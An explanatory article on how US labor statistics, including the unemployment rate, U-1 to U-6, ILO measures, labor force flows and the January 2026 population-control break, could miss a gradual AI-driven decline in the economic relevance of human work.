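# Measuring declining human economic relevance when people leave the labor statistics

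## What is being measured, and how do labor statistics count people?

Labor statistics are the regular official counts of who works, who is looking for work and what that work pays. The best known is the unemployment rate, the percentage of the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without a job. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it monthly, and the Federal Reserve watches it closely when setting interest rates. The rate tracks recessions well, when people lose jobs and start looking for new ones. It is less suited to tracking a slow change in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more and more work, and the people who would have done that work stop looking for jobs or never start. Whether other statistics would register such a change depends on what one wants to measure and how people are counted.

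### Relevance, jobs, income and welfare

The quantity of interest is economic relevance: how far production, and the incomes and incentives that follow from it, depends on human work. No statistical office publishes a number for it. Employment and income are easier to observe, and it is tempting to let them stand in, but both can part ways with relevance. A woman who lives on inherited shares may be rich, healthy and content, and no firm would produce less if she had never learned a trade. A claims clerk has a job and a salary. Yet if software could do his work tomorrow at the same cost, output hardly depends on him, and he will count as employed right up to the day his employer switches. (That another clerk could replace him is an older and different matter. The concern here is whether human work as a whole could go missing without production suffering much.)

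Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works through an economy where jobs and relevance come apart almost completely. Computers there can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, because an hour of human work saves computing power that has other uses. In the simplest version of the model, where every kind of work is essential to growth, long-run output is

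Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is output per unit of computing power. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If H is 10 units and Q is also 10, workers earn half of all income. If Q then grows to 990 while H stays at 10, they earn 1 percent, although everyone who had a job still has it at the same real wage. If they all stopped working, output would fall by 1 percent.

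An employment count would show no change between those two dates. Restrepo's result assumes perfect competition and describes a limit that the economy approaches over time, so it doesn't give a date or a path for reaching that limit. But it shows that full employment can coexist with almost no economic relevance, so even a perfect headcount of workers would be an incomplete measure.

### Why dependence on human work might matter

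*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if wages hold up, people's losses could be very large. It uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

The economic part of the argument starts with everyday work and spending. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee, for example, because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work themselves. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP and payments for labor about 60 percent. People also influence the economy deliberately, through boycotts, strikes or refusing to work in certain industries. But Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence of everyday work and spending matters more, and that people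 overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. Both kinds of influence weaken if human work is no longer needed, because strikes have little force against employers with AI alternatives and people without wages have little to spend.

They make a parallel case about governments, which have had reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights to them because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and capable workers. Their example of a government that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to listen to them. The example is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

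Pensioners are a difficulty for the argument. Most do no paid work, yet shops stock what they want and politicians court them because they have savings and votes. Perhaps everyone could live like that, on shares or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that state payments only shift the burden. A government that hands out AI-generated wealth to people who pay it little tax gains leverage over them, and they lose their leverage over it. The disagreement is therefore about whether property and votes still give people influence when nobody needs their work. The example of today's pensioners can't settle this, because they live among workers on whom production depends.

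Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks and labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. Restrepo's economy looks much like this, since wages stay decent while the labor share vanishes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because producers stop making resource-intensive goods for customers who can no longer pay much.

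Relative disempowerment would be the harder kind to notice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the economy "might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics", and there they mention GDP growth and technological advancement but not the unemployment rate (they also propose new metrics). Whether the unemployment rate belongs on that list depends on how surveys define unemployment.

### How the household survey sorts people

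The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, or household survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask a sample of about 60,000 eligible households about everyone aged 16 or over during one reference week, generally the week containing the 12th of the month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviewers read out set questions and record the answers, and a computer, not the interviewer, then applies the definitions to determine who is unemployed.

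The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sets out those definitions, which put every adult into one of three groups. The employed are people who, in the reference week, did at least one hour of paid work for an employer or in their own business, or worked at least 15 hours without pay in a family business or farm. People temporarily away from a job because of holiday, illness or a strike also count as employed. Volunteers and unpaid interns do not. Because one hour of paid work is enough, a freelance translator whose commissions have dwindled to an hour a week is counted the same way as a surgeon who works sixty hours.

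To count as unemployed, a person must pass three tests:

- no employment in the reference week;
- available for work in that week, apart from temporary illness;
- at least one specific, active effort to find a job in the four weeks ending with the reference week.

People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as unemployed even if they are not looking for work. Whether someone receives unemployment benefits does not affect how they are counted.

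Whether a jobless person counts as unemployed depends largely on whether their job search is "active". A search method is active if it could lead to a job offer without any further step by the job seeker. Sending an application, contacting an employer, asking friends for leads and announcing on social media that one is looking all count. Reading job postings and taking a training course do not. A programmer who loses her job, enrolls in a retraining program and reads job listings every evening is therefore classified as not in the labor force, the group for everyone who is neither employed nor unemployed.

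That group numbered 105.0 million in October 2026, against 7.1 million unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Most are in it for ordinary reasons such as retirement, study or family, and the Bureau notes that since the mid-1990s typically fewer than one in ten have reported wanting a job. In October 2026, 6.0 million did, and the broader official measures include some of them. If half a million displaced workers joined the group, it would grow by less than half a percent.

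### Three ratios and their denominators

The Bureau turns the three groups into three ratios, here with the October 2026 figures in millions:

| Ratio | Formula | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ labor force × 100 | 7.068 ÷ 170.683 = 4.1 percent |
| Participation rate | labor force ÷ civilian noninstitutional population × 100 | 170.683 ÷ 275.682 = 61.9 percent |
| Employment-population ratio | employed ÷ civilian noninstitutional population × 100 | 163.615 ÷ 275.682 = 59.3 percent |

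Only the unemployment rate uses the labor force as its denominator, so people outside the labor force are missing from both its numerator and its denominator. The other two ratios include them in the denominator.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* defines the civilian noninstitutional population as people aged 16 and over who live in the 50 states or the District of Columbia and are neither on active military duty nor confined to an institution. Foreign citizens living in the country are included unless they live on embassy premises. People in prisons, jails, detention centers and nursing homes are excluded, so when a jobless man goes to prison, he drops out of all three calculations and the employment-population ratio rises very slightly.

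Since the survey reaches only a sample, statisticians give each respondent a weight, roughly the number of people in the population that respondent represents. They adjust the weights until they add up to outside estimates of the population by characteristics such as age and sex, called population controls. The Bureau introduces updated controls every January.

A comparison across a January can thus reflect a change in the estimates as well as any change in what people are doing. In the levels published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment fell from 4.6 percent in November 2025 to 4.1 percent in October 2026, and the employment-population ratio fell from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. The fall in the ratio is weak evidence that the share of adults with work declined. New population controls were introduced between the two months, and in its November 2025 figures the Bureau treated a change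 in the ratio as statistically significant only if it was at least 0.33 of a point.

### The payroll survey

The monthly headline about jobs "added" or "lost" comes from a different source, the Current Employment Statistics survey, also called the payroll survey. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with about 622,000 worksites. It counts jobs on payrolls, so someone with two jobs is counted twice. It excludes farm workers, unpaid family workers, people employed in private households and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated, which is the main reason the household survey's employment total is higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces an adjusted household series for comparing the two.

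The payroll survey measures monthly changes in employment much more precisely than the household survey. A change of about 122,000 is statistically significant in the payroll survey, compared with about 650,000 in the household survey. The Bureau also corrects the payroll survey once a year against nearly complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records. But employers can report only on the people they pay, so the survey can't distinguish a jobless worker who is searching from one who has given up, and it can't provide an unemployment rate.

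Both surveys appear in the same monthly release, and they can make an odd pair. The Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) had employers cutting 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while unemployment fell to 4 percent. A loss of 6,000 is far too small to tell apart from zero. As for unemployment, Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, connects the fall with a labor force that shrank by about 178,000 in the month, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives a participation rate of 61.8 percent, down a tenth of a point. (Rainey also reports a fall of 1 million in the labor force over the year, but that span crosses January's change of population controls and so is not a clean count of people leaving.)

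Analysts interpreted the release in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called it "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed to how few industries were hiring. Weinberg's interpretation holds only if most people outside the labor force do not want work, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

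### Three ways out of the headline figure

Labor force exit is a move from employment or unemployment to neither working nor looking for work. The programmer on the retraining course was counted as unemployed while she was applying for jobs. When she stopped applying, she left the labor force and was no longer counted as unemployed, though she was no closer to a job.

Non-entry means never getting a first job. The household survey counts unemployed people looking for their first job as new entrants, and there were 778,000 of them in October 2026. They include graduates who apply for jobs without success. A graduate who sees no point in applying is outside the labor force, and because he never had a job, there is no layoff to record. Non-entry could begin well before the work itself is automated. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once a task becomes a candidate for automation, people and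 firms will have less reason to invest in the skills for it.

People who leave the labor force or never enter it still count in the denominators of the participation rate and the employment-population ratio, so both ratios are lower than they would be if those people were working. People whom the interviewers never reach, however, supply no answers to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists failing to sample a segment of the population, and failing to get information from everyone in the sample, among the errors that can affect its surveys. The survey weights fill these gaps by letting the people who answer stand in for those who don't, which does no harm if the two groups are similar. But if the missing people work less often than the respondents who stand in for them, the employment-population ratio comes out too high, and no one could detect the error from the ratio alone.

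## How can unemployment fall while people lose work?

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, all of whom answer the household survey. Six hundred have jobs, 30 are unemployed and 370 are outside the labor force. Then employers lay off 60 people, of whom 20 start looking for work and 40 see no point in looking. The layoffs also discourage the people who were already unemployed, and 25 of those 30 stop looking.

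| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 600 | 600 − 60 = 540 |
| Unemployed | 30 | 30 + 20 − 25 = 25 |
| Outside the labor force | 370 | 370 + 40 + 25 = 435 |
| Unemployment rate | 30 ÷ 630 = 4.8 percent | 25 ÷ 565 = 4.4 percent |
| Participation rate | 630 ÷ 1,000 = 63.0 percent | 565 ÷ 1,000 = 56.5 percent |
| Employment-population ratio | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60.0 percent | 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54.0 percent |

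The town has lost one job in ten, yet its unemployment rate has fallen. If all 60 people who lost their jobs had looked for work and nobody else had stopped looking, the town would have 90 unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 14.3 percent. The employment-population ratio would be 54 percent in both cases.

### When exit lowers the rate

If E is the number of employed people and U is the number of unemployed people, the unemployment rate is U ÷ (E + U), which rises and falls with U ÷ E. So the rate falls whenever the number of unemployed people shrinks by a larger percentage than the number of employed people. In the town, unemployment shrank by 17 percent and employment by 10 percent.

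That rule covers every kind of change, including hiring. To isolate exit, suppose that x people leave the labor force and that a share z of them were unemployed. The new rate is (U − zx) ÷ (E + U − x). Setting this below the old rate and simplifying makes x drop out, and the condition is

z > U ÷ (E + U)

People leaving the labor force lower the unemployment rate if the unemployed make up a larger share of those leaving than of the labor force. At 4.8 percent unemployment, this takes only one job seeker among every 20 people who leave.

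When people go straight from a job to not looking for work, the unemployment rate rises, because the same number of unemployed people belong to a smaller labor force. If the town's 40 had done this and nothing else had happened, the rate would have been 30 ÷ 590, or 5.1 percent. In a whole country the effect is tiny. If a million employed Americans had stopped working in October 2026 and not looked for other work, unemployment would have been 4.17 percent instead of 4.14. Job loss of this kind therefore raises the rate very little, but it can't lower it. The rate falls only when people who were already searching give up or find work.

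How many have to give up depends on what the newly jobless do. Say that L people lose their jobs, that a share s of them search, that q of the earlier unemployed give up, and that nobody is hired. Employment becomes E − L and unemployment becomes U + sL − q, so the rate falls if

q > L × (s + U ÷ E)

For the town, the right-hand side is 60 × (1/3 + 1/20) = 23. If exactly 23 people had given up, the rate would have stayed at 4.8 percent, but 25 did, so the rate fell. If none of the 60 job losers had searched, the threshold would have been only 3.

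Non-entry affects the statistics much as direct exit does. Suppose that 60 of the town's original 600 workers retire, that their employers don't replace them, and that 60 young people who would have taken those jobs reach adulthood without ever looking for work. Nobody has lost a job, and unemployment rises slightly to 5.3 percent. The town now has 1,060 adults, and its employment-population ratio is 50.9 percent, compared with 56.6 percent if the young people had taken the jobs.

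### The monthly flows

The town's changes happen all at once, while in a real economy people move between the three groups all the time. The household survey interviews most households for several months in a row, so the Bureau can compare a person's status in one month with the month before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) gives these movements, here in thousands and adjusted for the season:

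| Status in September | Employed in October | Unemployed in October | Outside the labor force in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 156,678 | 1,561 | 4,872 |
| Unemployed | 1,865 | 3,683 | 1,559 |
| Outside the labor force | 5,026 | 1,811 | 98,234 |

About three times as many people went from a job to outside the labor force as to unemployment, a higher ratio than the town's 40 to 20. But the flows don't record why people moved. Many of the 4.9 million were presumably retiring, going back to college or taking time off. Some may not have changed anything, because a person who describes the same odd jobs differently in two interviews is also counted as having moved.

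The town is less realistic about giving up. There, 25 of 30 job seekers stopped searching, or 83 percent. In October about 22 percent of unemployed Americans left the labor force, and 26 percent found jobs. A real town would probably need several months to lose so many job seekers. Nor was giving up on the increase nationally. FRED's *Labor Force Flows Unemployed to Not in Labor Force (LNS17900000)* (2026), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has between 1.65 and 1.77 million people a month making that move from December 2025 to April 2026, compared with October's 1.56 million. (Unemployment also fell over the year, and with fewer job seekers there are fewer who can give up.)

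In October, 6.4 million people left the labor force and 6.8 million joined it. The labor force grew by 421,000, which is the difference between those two flows plus a small amount for deaths, sixteenth birthdays and adjusted population totals. So the labor force can shrink by a hundred thousand or two even when only the usual six million or so people leave, if slightly fewer than usual join. Non-entry would appear only as a smaller inflow.

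### The jobs report of December 4, 2026

In November, the number of payroll jobs fell by 6,000, the labor force shrank by 178,000 people and unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Some commentators thought these figures resembled the town's. Rainey wrote that unemployment had fallen "for what economists call the wrong reason", because workers had dropped out of the labor force. Elise Gould made the same point in *A weakening labor market*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, but added that the employment-population ratio had not changed.

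The "wrong reason" reading holds up arithmetically, because hardly any of the fall in unemployment came from a net gain in employment. October's counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give an unemployment rate of 4.14 percent. If 178,000 unemployed people had left the labor force and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been 4.04 percent. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the actual rate at 4.03 percent. Together with the smaller labor force, that rate implies about 6.87 million unemployed people, some 200,000 fewer than in October, while the number of employed people rose by only about 20,000. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data, gives matching rounded figures of 6.9 million unemployed and an employment-population ratio of 59.3 percent, the same as in October.

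But employment in the household survey did not fall in November 2026 either, so there was no job loss comparable to the 60 jobs that departures from the labor force masked in the town.

Berger's reply rests partly on the prime-age employment-population ratio, which covers people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished their education and few of whom have retired. The ratio was 80.70 percent in both months. If people of that age had been losing work, it would have fallen whether or not they kept searching. This is a good answer to the claim that November showed a hidden loss of jobs, but the ratio leaves out everyone under 25, and so most people looking for a first job. A single month is also weak evidence in either direction.

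He also thinks that commentators expect too many new jobs. Because the labor force is growing slowly, he considers the average gain of 47,000 jobs a month over the previous three months enough to lower unemployment slightly. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, puts trend growth at 30,000 to 60,000 a month, given near-zero net immigration, and notes that the survey's error depends on the total number of jobs, roughly 160 million, and not on how fast that number is growing. With a trend that close to zero, some months will come out negative by chance. The Bureau was cautious, describing the unemployment rate as having "changed little", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

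July 2026 was a closer match to the town. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of employed people fell by 87,000 that month and the number of unemployed by 178,000. The unemployment rate fell from 4.2 to 4.1 percent and the employment-population ratio from 59.0 to 58.9 percent. In late August, *Unemployment Is Down. But the Labor Market May Be Weaker*, an analysis by the think tank Demos, presented July as a clear example of the rate falling because people leave the labor force. Eight days later, the Bureau reported that the labor force had grown by 683,000 in August and employment by 569,000. July's dip may have been real and brief, but a change of 87,000 in household employment is far below the roughly 650,000 that the survey can reliably detect. Someone looking for hidden job loss would need to see the pattern persist for many months.

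### The January 2026 break

Rainey reported that the labor force fell by 1 million over the year, but Berger thinks this fall is probably not real. The Bureau changed its population controls in January 2026 and did not revise the figures for earlier months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the size of the break by weighting the same December 2025 interviews twice, once with the old population controls and once with the new (*Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026*, 2026). The new weights lowered the estimated labor force by 1,417,000 and estimated employment by 1,432,000. They also lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points and the employment-population ratio by 0.5, while the unemployment rate stayed at 4.1 percent.

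The new controls, which draw on more detailed results of the 2020 census, lower the estimated adult population by only 231,000, so the new total explains little of this. The make-up of the population changes more, with 1.5 million fewer men and 1.3 million more women. The men removed are mostly aged 25 to 54, when most men work, and the women added are mostly 65 or over, when most women don't. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is included in it.

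The Bureau's own tables make it possible to check how much of the year's decline comes from the break. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A. Household data, seasonally adjusted* covers September 2025 and September 2026. Subtracting the effect measured in December gives a rough corrected change, in thousands:

| | Published change, September 2025 to September 2026 | Effect of the new controls | Change without that effect |
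|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | −504 | −1,432 | +928 |
| Unemployed | −496 | +15 | −511 |
| Labor force | −999 | −1,417 | +418 |
| Outside the labor force | +2,328 | +1,185 | +1,143 |

The published figures for the whole year resemble the town's. Employment and unemployment each fell by half a million, and the unemployment rate fell from 4.4 to 4.2 percent. Without the break, employment grew by more than 900,000 and the employment-population ratio was 59.2 percent in both Septembers, so the apparent job loss was an artefact of the break. Participation still fell slightly, from about 62.0 to 61.8 percent, and an ageing population may be one reason.

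The Bureau makes a more careful correction in its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, which carries the new controls back to April 2020. For each month, statisticians multiply the official figure by the ratio of the new population estimate to the old one, then by a second factor that accounts for the changed mix of ages and sexes. They calculated this second factor from the December 2025 interviews. Berger finds that the labor force in this series grew by 337,000 in the year to November 2026. That is still a sharp slowdown from the year before, when it grew by more than a million.

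Berger's figure is not final. The series adjusts for the mix of ages and sexes by the same factor in every month since April 2020, and the Bureau warns that this can't capture when the changes really happened. Berger also notes that the Census Bureau will release new population estimates within weeks, which may imply that the labor force did shrink. For now the evidence favors slow growth over a decline, but a gain of 337,000 is small next to a correction of 1.4 million.

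The break also appears in the flow data, which include a residual category for employed people who drop out of the count because of estimated deaths or adjusted population totals. FRED's *Employed to Other Marginal Outflows (LNS18200000)* (2026) shows 1,043,000 people in this category for January 2026, compared with between 27,000 and 57,000 in each of the next four months. An analyst who saw employment fall that January could have learned from this category that most of the decline came from the change in population weights, not from people losing work.

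Breaks can also make the population appear to surge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table. Changes in selected labor force indicators* shows the adult population growing by 5.2 million in the year to November 2025, with 3.4 million of that in the three months from November 2024 to February 2025. Normal growth is roughly 120,000 to 220,000 a month, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year*.

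Removing the breaks can also make the labor market look weaker. The Federal Reserve Board's *Harmonized Population and Labor Force Statistics* (2025), a separate attempt to smooth them out, shows a notably larger labor force shortfall after the pandemic than the official data. A break can therefore hide a real exit from the labor force as well as create a false one. If AI led half a million people to leave the labor force over a year, that would be about a third the size of the January 2026 revision. Someone comparing published levels from before and after a January revision could easily miss a loss of that size, or see one in a year when none had happened.

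## Which people without jobs do the broader official measures include?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does publish figures that include some people who have stopped searching. They appear every month next to the official unemployment rate, which is the third in a set of six measures, U-1 to U-6. Commentators often call the broadest of them, U-6, the "real" unemployment rate. The definitions here follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026):

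| Measure | People counted | Divided by | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | people unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | labor force | 1.9 percent |
| U-2 | unemployed people who lost a job or finished a temporary one | labor force | 1.9 percent |
| U-3 | all unemployed people (the official rate) | labor force | 4.1 percent |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | labor force plus discouraged workers | 4.4 percent |
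| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else who is marginally attached | labor force plus all marginally attached people | 5.1 percent |
| U-6 | U-5 plus people working part time who want full-time work | same as U-5 | 7.9 percent |

Marginally attached people are outside the labor force. They want a job, could take one now, and have searched in the past 12 months but not in the past four weeks. Some of them, called discouraged workers, give a job-market reason for not searching, such as that there are no jobs for them or that they lack the skills. The others, nearly three-quarters of marginally attached people, give reasons such as child care, transport, ill health or a training course.

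U-5 and U-6 include the programmer on the retraining course for a year after her last application, provided she could start work now. U-4 excludes her because she isn't searching on account of the course. If the course prevents her from taking a job, none of the six measures includes her. They also exclude the graduate who saw no point in applying anywhere, because he has never searched.

*Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, describes a further condition for discouraged workers. Someone who held a job within the past year must have searched since leaving it. In the imaginary town, U-5 would rise from 4.8 percent to 50 ÷ 590, or 8.5 percent, if the 25 job seekers who gave up still wanted work and could start. That is an improvement on the official rate, which fell, but U-5 would still leave out the 40 job losers who never searched.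 Including them would raise it to 14.3 percent.

U-6 adds only people with jobs to those counted in U-5, so it includes no more people without jobs. Of the 13.5 million people in its October numerator, 7.1 million were officially unemployed, 4.8 million were working part time involuntarily and only 1.6 million were outside the labor force. Its monthly changes often reflect working hours more than people giving up looking for work. The measure rose from 7.6 to 7.9 percent in October, mainly because the number of involuntary part-time workers increased by 339,000. That group shrank by 8 percent in November, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). This decline alone would lower U-6 by about 0.2 percentage points.

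U-5 is better than U-4 for tracking people who have given up searching. It was 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points above the official rate in every month from January to October 2026, and the gap did not steadily widen, so the group that has recently stopped searching doesn't seem to be growing much. U-4 is harder to use because there are so few discouraged workers. There were 651,000 in November 2025, up 94,000 in two months, but under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' test, a change had to reach about 150,000 to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

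### The international measures

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations labor agency, has a parallel set of measures called LU1 to LU4. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians set them out in its 2013 *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization*, a standard for national statistical offices. The main difference is the potential labor force, which consists of people who want a job and are available but aren't searching, and people who are searching but can't start yet. People can belong to this group without having searched in the past year.

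The Bureau doesn't publish these four measures, but its October counts allow a rough calculation:

| Measure | People counted | Divided by | United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LU1 | unemployed people | labor force | 4.1 percent |
| LU2 | LU1 plus employed people who want and could work more hours | labor force | about 7.0 percent |
| LU3 | LU1 plus the potential labor force | labor force plus potential labor force | 5.1 to 7.4 percent |
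| LU4 | LU3 plus employed people who want and could work more hours | labor force plus potential labor force | 7.9 to 10.1 percent |

LU3 and LU4 are ranges because the published totals don't show how many of the 6.0 million people outside the labor force who want a job meet the international conditions. The lower figures include only the 1.6 million who are marginally attached, and the upper figures include all 6.0 million. (LU2 and LU4 use the American count of involuntary part-time workers, which is close to the international definition but not identical.)

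LU3, the international measure, would include a graduate who never applied for a job, but only if he told an interviewer that he wanted one and could start. It is therefore clearly better than U-5 at capturing people who never enter the labor force.

### How "discouraged" came to require a recent search

American statisticians have argued since at least the early 1960s about whether wanting a job is enough for someone to be counted as unemployed. Hamel and Tucker (1985) recount that critics at the time disagreed about whether the official figures overstated or understated unemployment. President Kennedy appointed a committee under the economist Robert Gordon to investigate. In its 1962 report, the committee asked for more detail about people who weren't looking for work because they believed they wouldn't find any.

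From 1967, interviewers asked people outside the labor force whether they wanted a job "now" and, if so, why they weren't looking. Those who gave only discouraged reasons counted as discouraged, however long ago they had last searched. The same revision tightened the definition of unemployment, which until then could include people who volunteered that they would have been looking for work, except that there was none in their line or area.

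A second review, the Levitan Commission, objected to the new category in 1979. According to Castillo (1998), in *Persons outside the labor force who want a job*, the commission found the definition too subjective, because people could say they wanted a job without specifying the pay or conditions, and arbitrary, because statisticians inferred whether people were available from their reasons for not looking. Evidence presented to the commission indicated that discouraged workers were no more closely tied to the labor market than other people who wanted a job. The commission proposed requiring a past job search, preferably within the previous six months, according to Financial Advisor's *What's Really Wrong With the Unemployment Rate*.

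The Secretary of Labor accepted the idea two years later, but there was no money to test it until the Bureau redesigned the whole survey. The new questionnaire took effect in January 1994. It set a limit of a year instead of six months and included a direct question about availability. The number of discouraged workers fell by roughly half, to about 500,000. Bregger and Haugen (1995) then introduced the present measures, U-1 to U-6, which replaced seven measures dating from 1976.

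Halving the number of discouraged workers has only a modest effect on the rates. If the old definition still gave twice the new count, October 2026 would have about 900,000 discouraged workers and a U-4 of 4.6 percent instead of 4.4. The group has mattered more in other countries. Japan's official unemployment rate around 1990 was far below the American one, but the two rates converged once analysts added involuntary part-time workers and discouraged workers.

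The redesign also shows how much the results can depend on the questionnaire. Under the old procedure, interviewers could ask a woman who looked like a homemaker whether she had spent most of the week "keeping house or something else", without mentioning work. The new questions are the same for everyone, and interviewers ask people who say they are retired whether they want a job. In an 18-month trial alongside the regular survey, the new questionnaire gave an unemployment rate of 7.3 percent for 1993, compared with 6.8 percent in the regular survey. Among people aged 65 and over, the rates were 4.7 and 3.1 percent.

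Some of that difference was probably an artefact of the trial. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) reports that the Bureau switched the trial households back to the old questionnaire in January 1994, when the regular survey adopted the new one. If the new questions had been raising the unemployment rate, the trial households should then have had the lower rate, but theirs remained higher. Polivka and Miller suggest that the sample, the supervision of interviewers or the knowledge of being in an experiment may have affected the answers. Half a percentage point on the official rate equals about 850,000 unemployed people in today's labor force.

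### Are unemployment and nonparticipation different states?

The argument over definitions depends partly on whether jobless people who say they are searching are more likely to find work than those who aren't. If both groups are equally likely to find work, the distinction between them is little more than a label, and the official unemployment rate depends on where statisticians draw the line.

Kim Clark and Lawrence Summers argued in 1979 that the line between being unemployed and being out of the labor force was very blurred. They followed monthly moves between employment, unemployment and nonparticipation and found that nearly half of all spells of unemployment ended with the person leaving the labor force rather than finding a job. Many of those people were soon searching again, so spells of unemployment looked short even though the same people went without work for much longer. The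 pattern persists. Among Americans who stopped being unemployed between September and October 2026, 46 percent left the labor force.

Part of this apparent movement comes from mistaken answers in the survey. Summers and James Poterba later used repeat interviews to estimate such errors and concluded in 1986 that the raw data greatly overstate movement in and out of the labor force.

Christopher Flinn and James Heckman put the question as a statistical test in 1983. If unemployment and nonparticipation are the same state, then the rate at which people move into jobs should be the same from both:

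rate(unemployed → employed) = rate(nonparticipant → employed)

In a study of young white American men who had finished high school, the unemployed moved into jobs faster than those outside the labor force, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. This is what one would expect if searching helps to produce job offers. The result is persuasive for the men in the sample, but young men starting out are an unusual group, so it is weak evidence about people such as a 58-year-old whose trade has disappeared.

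Using Canadian data, Stephen Jones and Craig Riddell (1999) tested whether nonparticipants who wanted work but weren't searching for it belonged with the unemployed, with nonparticipants who didn't want work, or in a separate group. If they belonged with the other nonparticipants, the two groups would be equally likely to move into employment and equally likely to move into unemployment. If they belonged with the unemployed, the two groups would be equally likely to move into employment and equally likely to become nonparticipants who didn't want work. Jones and Riddell rejected both hypotheses. Nonparticipants who wanted work were less likely to find jobs than the unemployed, but more likely than nonparticipants who didn't want work. Some of them, such as people waiting to be recalled by an employer, behaved much like the unemployed.

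For the United States, Castillo matched survey answers from 1994 with answers from the same people a year later. Her results, in percent, bear directly on the 1994 definition:

| Status in 1994 | Employed in 1995 | Unemployed in 1995 | Outside the labor force in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 53.1 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| Marginally attached | 30.8 | 16.7 | 52.5 |
| Discouraged workers only | 27.4 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
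| Wanted a job, but not marginally attached | 30.8 | 8.1 | 61.0 |

Searching now makes a large difference, which supports Flinn and Heckman. Having searched in the past year seems to matter much less. People who met the conditions for marginal attachment were more likely to be searching again a year later, but exactly as likely to have a job as people who wanted work and didn't meet them. By that standard there is little reason to include the 1.6 million marginally attached Americans in U-5 and leave out the other 4.4 million who say they want a job. (Castillo could only match people who stayed at the same address and answered both times, and the discouraged group was small.)

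In Castillo's data, discouraged workers were slightly less likely than other marginally attached people to be working or looking for work a year later. Castillo suggests that some people may say they want a job because it is the respectable answer, or that the obstacles may be so great that they stay discouraged for a long time. The survey answers can't show which explanation is right, and only the second matters for lasting displacement.

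### Giving every jobless person a weight

If people without jobs differ by degrees, a yes-or-no classification throws away information. Andreas Hornstein, Marianna Kudlyak and Fabian Lange proposed an alternative in 2014, the Non-Employment Index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond has published. It includes every adult without a job, weighted by how likely people in the same situation are to find work:

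NEI = 100 × (w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + … + wₖNₖ) ÷ P, where wᵢ = fᵢ ÷ fₛ

Nᵢ is the number of people in group i, P is the adult population, and fᵢ is the average share of group i who move into a job within a month. For the short-term unemployed, this share is fₛ, so their weight is 1. The groups also include the long-term unemployed, several kinds of people who want a job, and students, retired people, disabled people and others who don't want one. A variant adds involuntary part-time workers.

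A version with only two groups shows how it works. In October 2026, 26.2 percent of the previous month's unemployed had moved into jobs, and 4.8 percent of the people who had been outside the labor force. With a weight of 1 for the unemployed, the weight for everyone else is 4.8 ÷ 26.2, or 0.18. The index is then

100 × (7.07 + 0.18 × 105.0) ÷ 275.7 = 9.5 percent

About 73 percent of the total comes from people outside the labor force. Each of them is unlikely to start a job in a given month, but they outnumber unemployed people 15 to 1.

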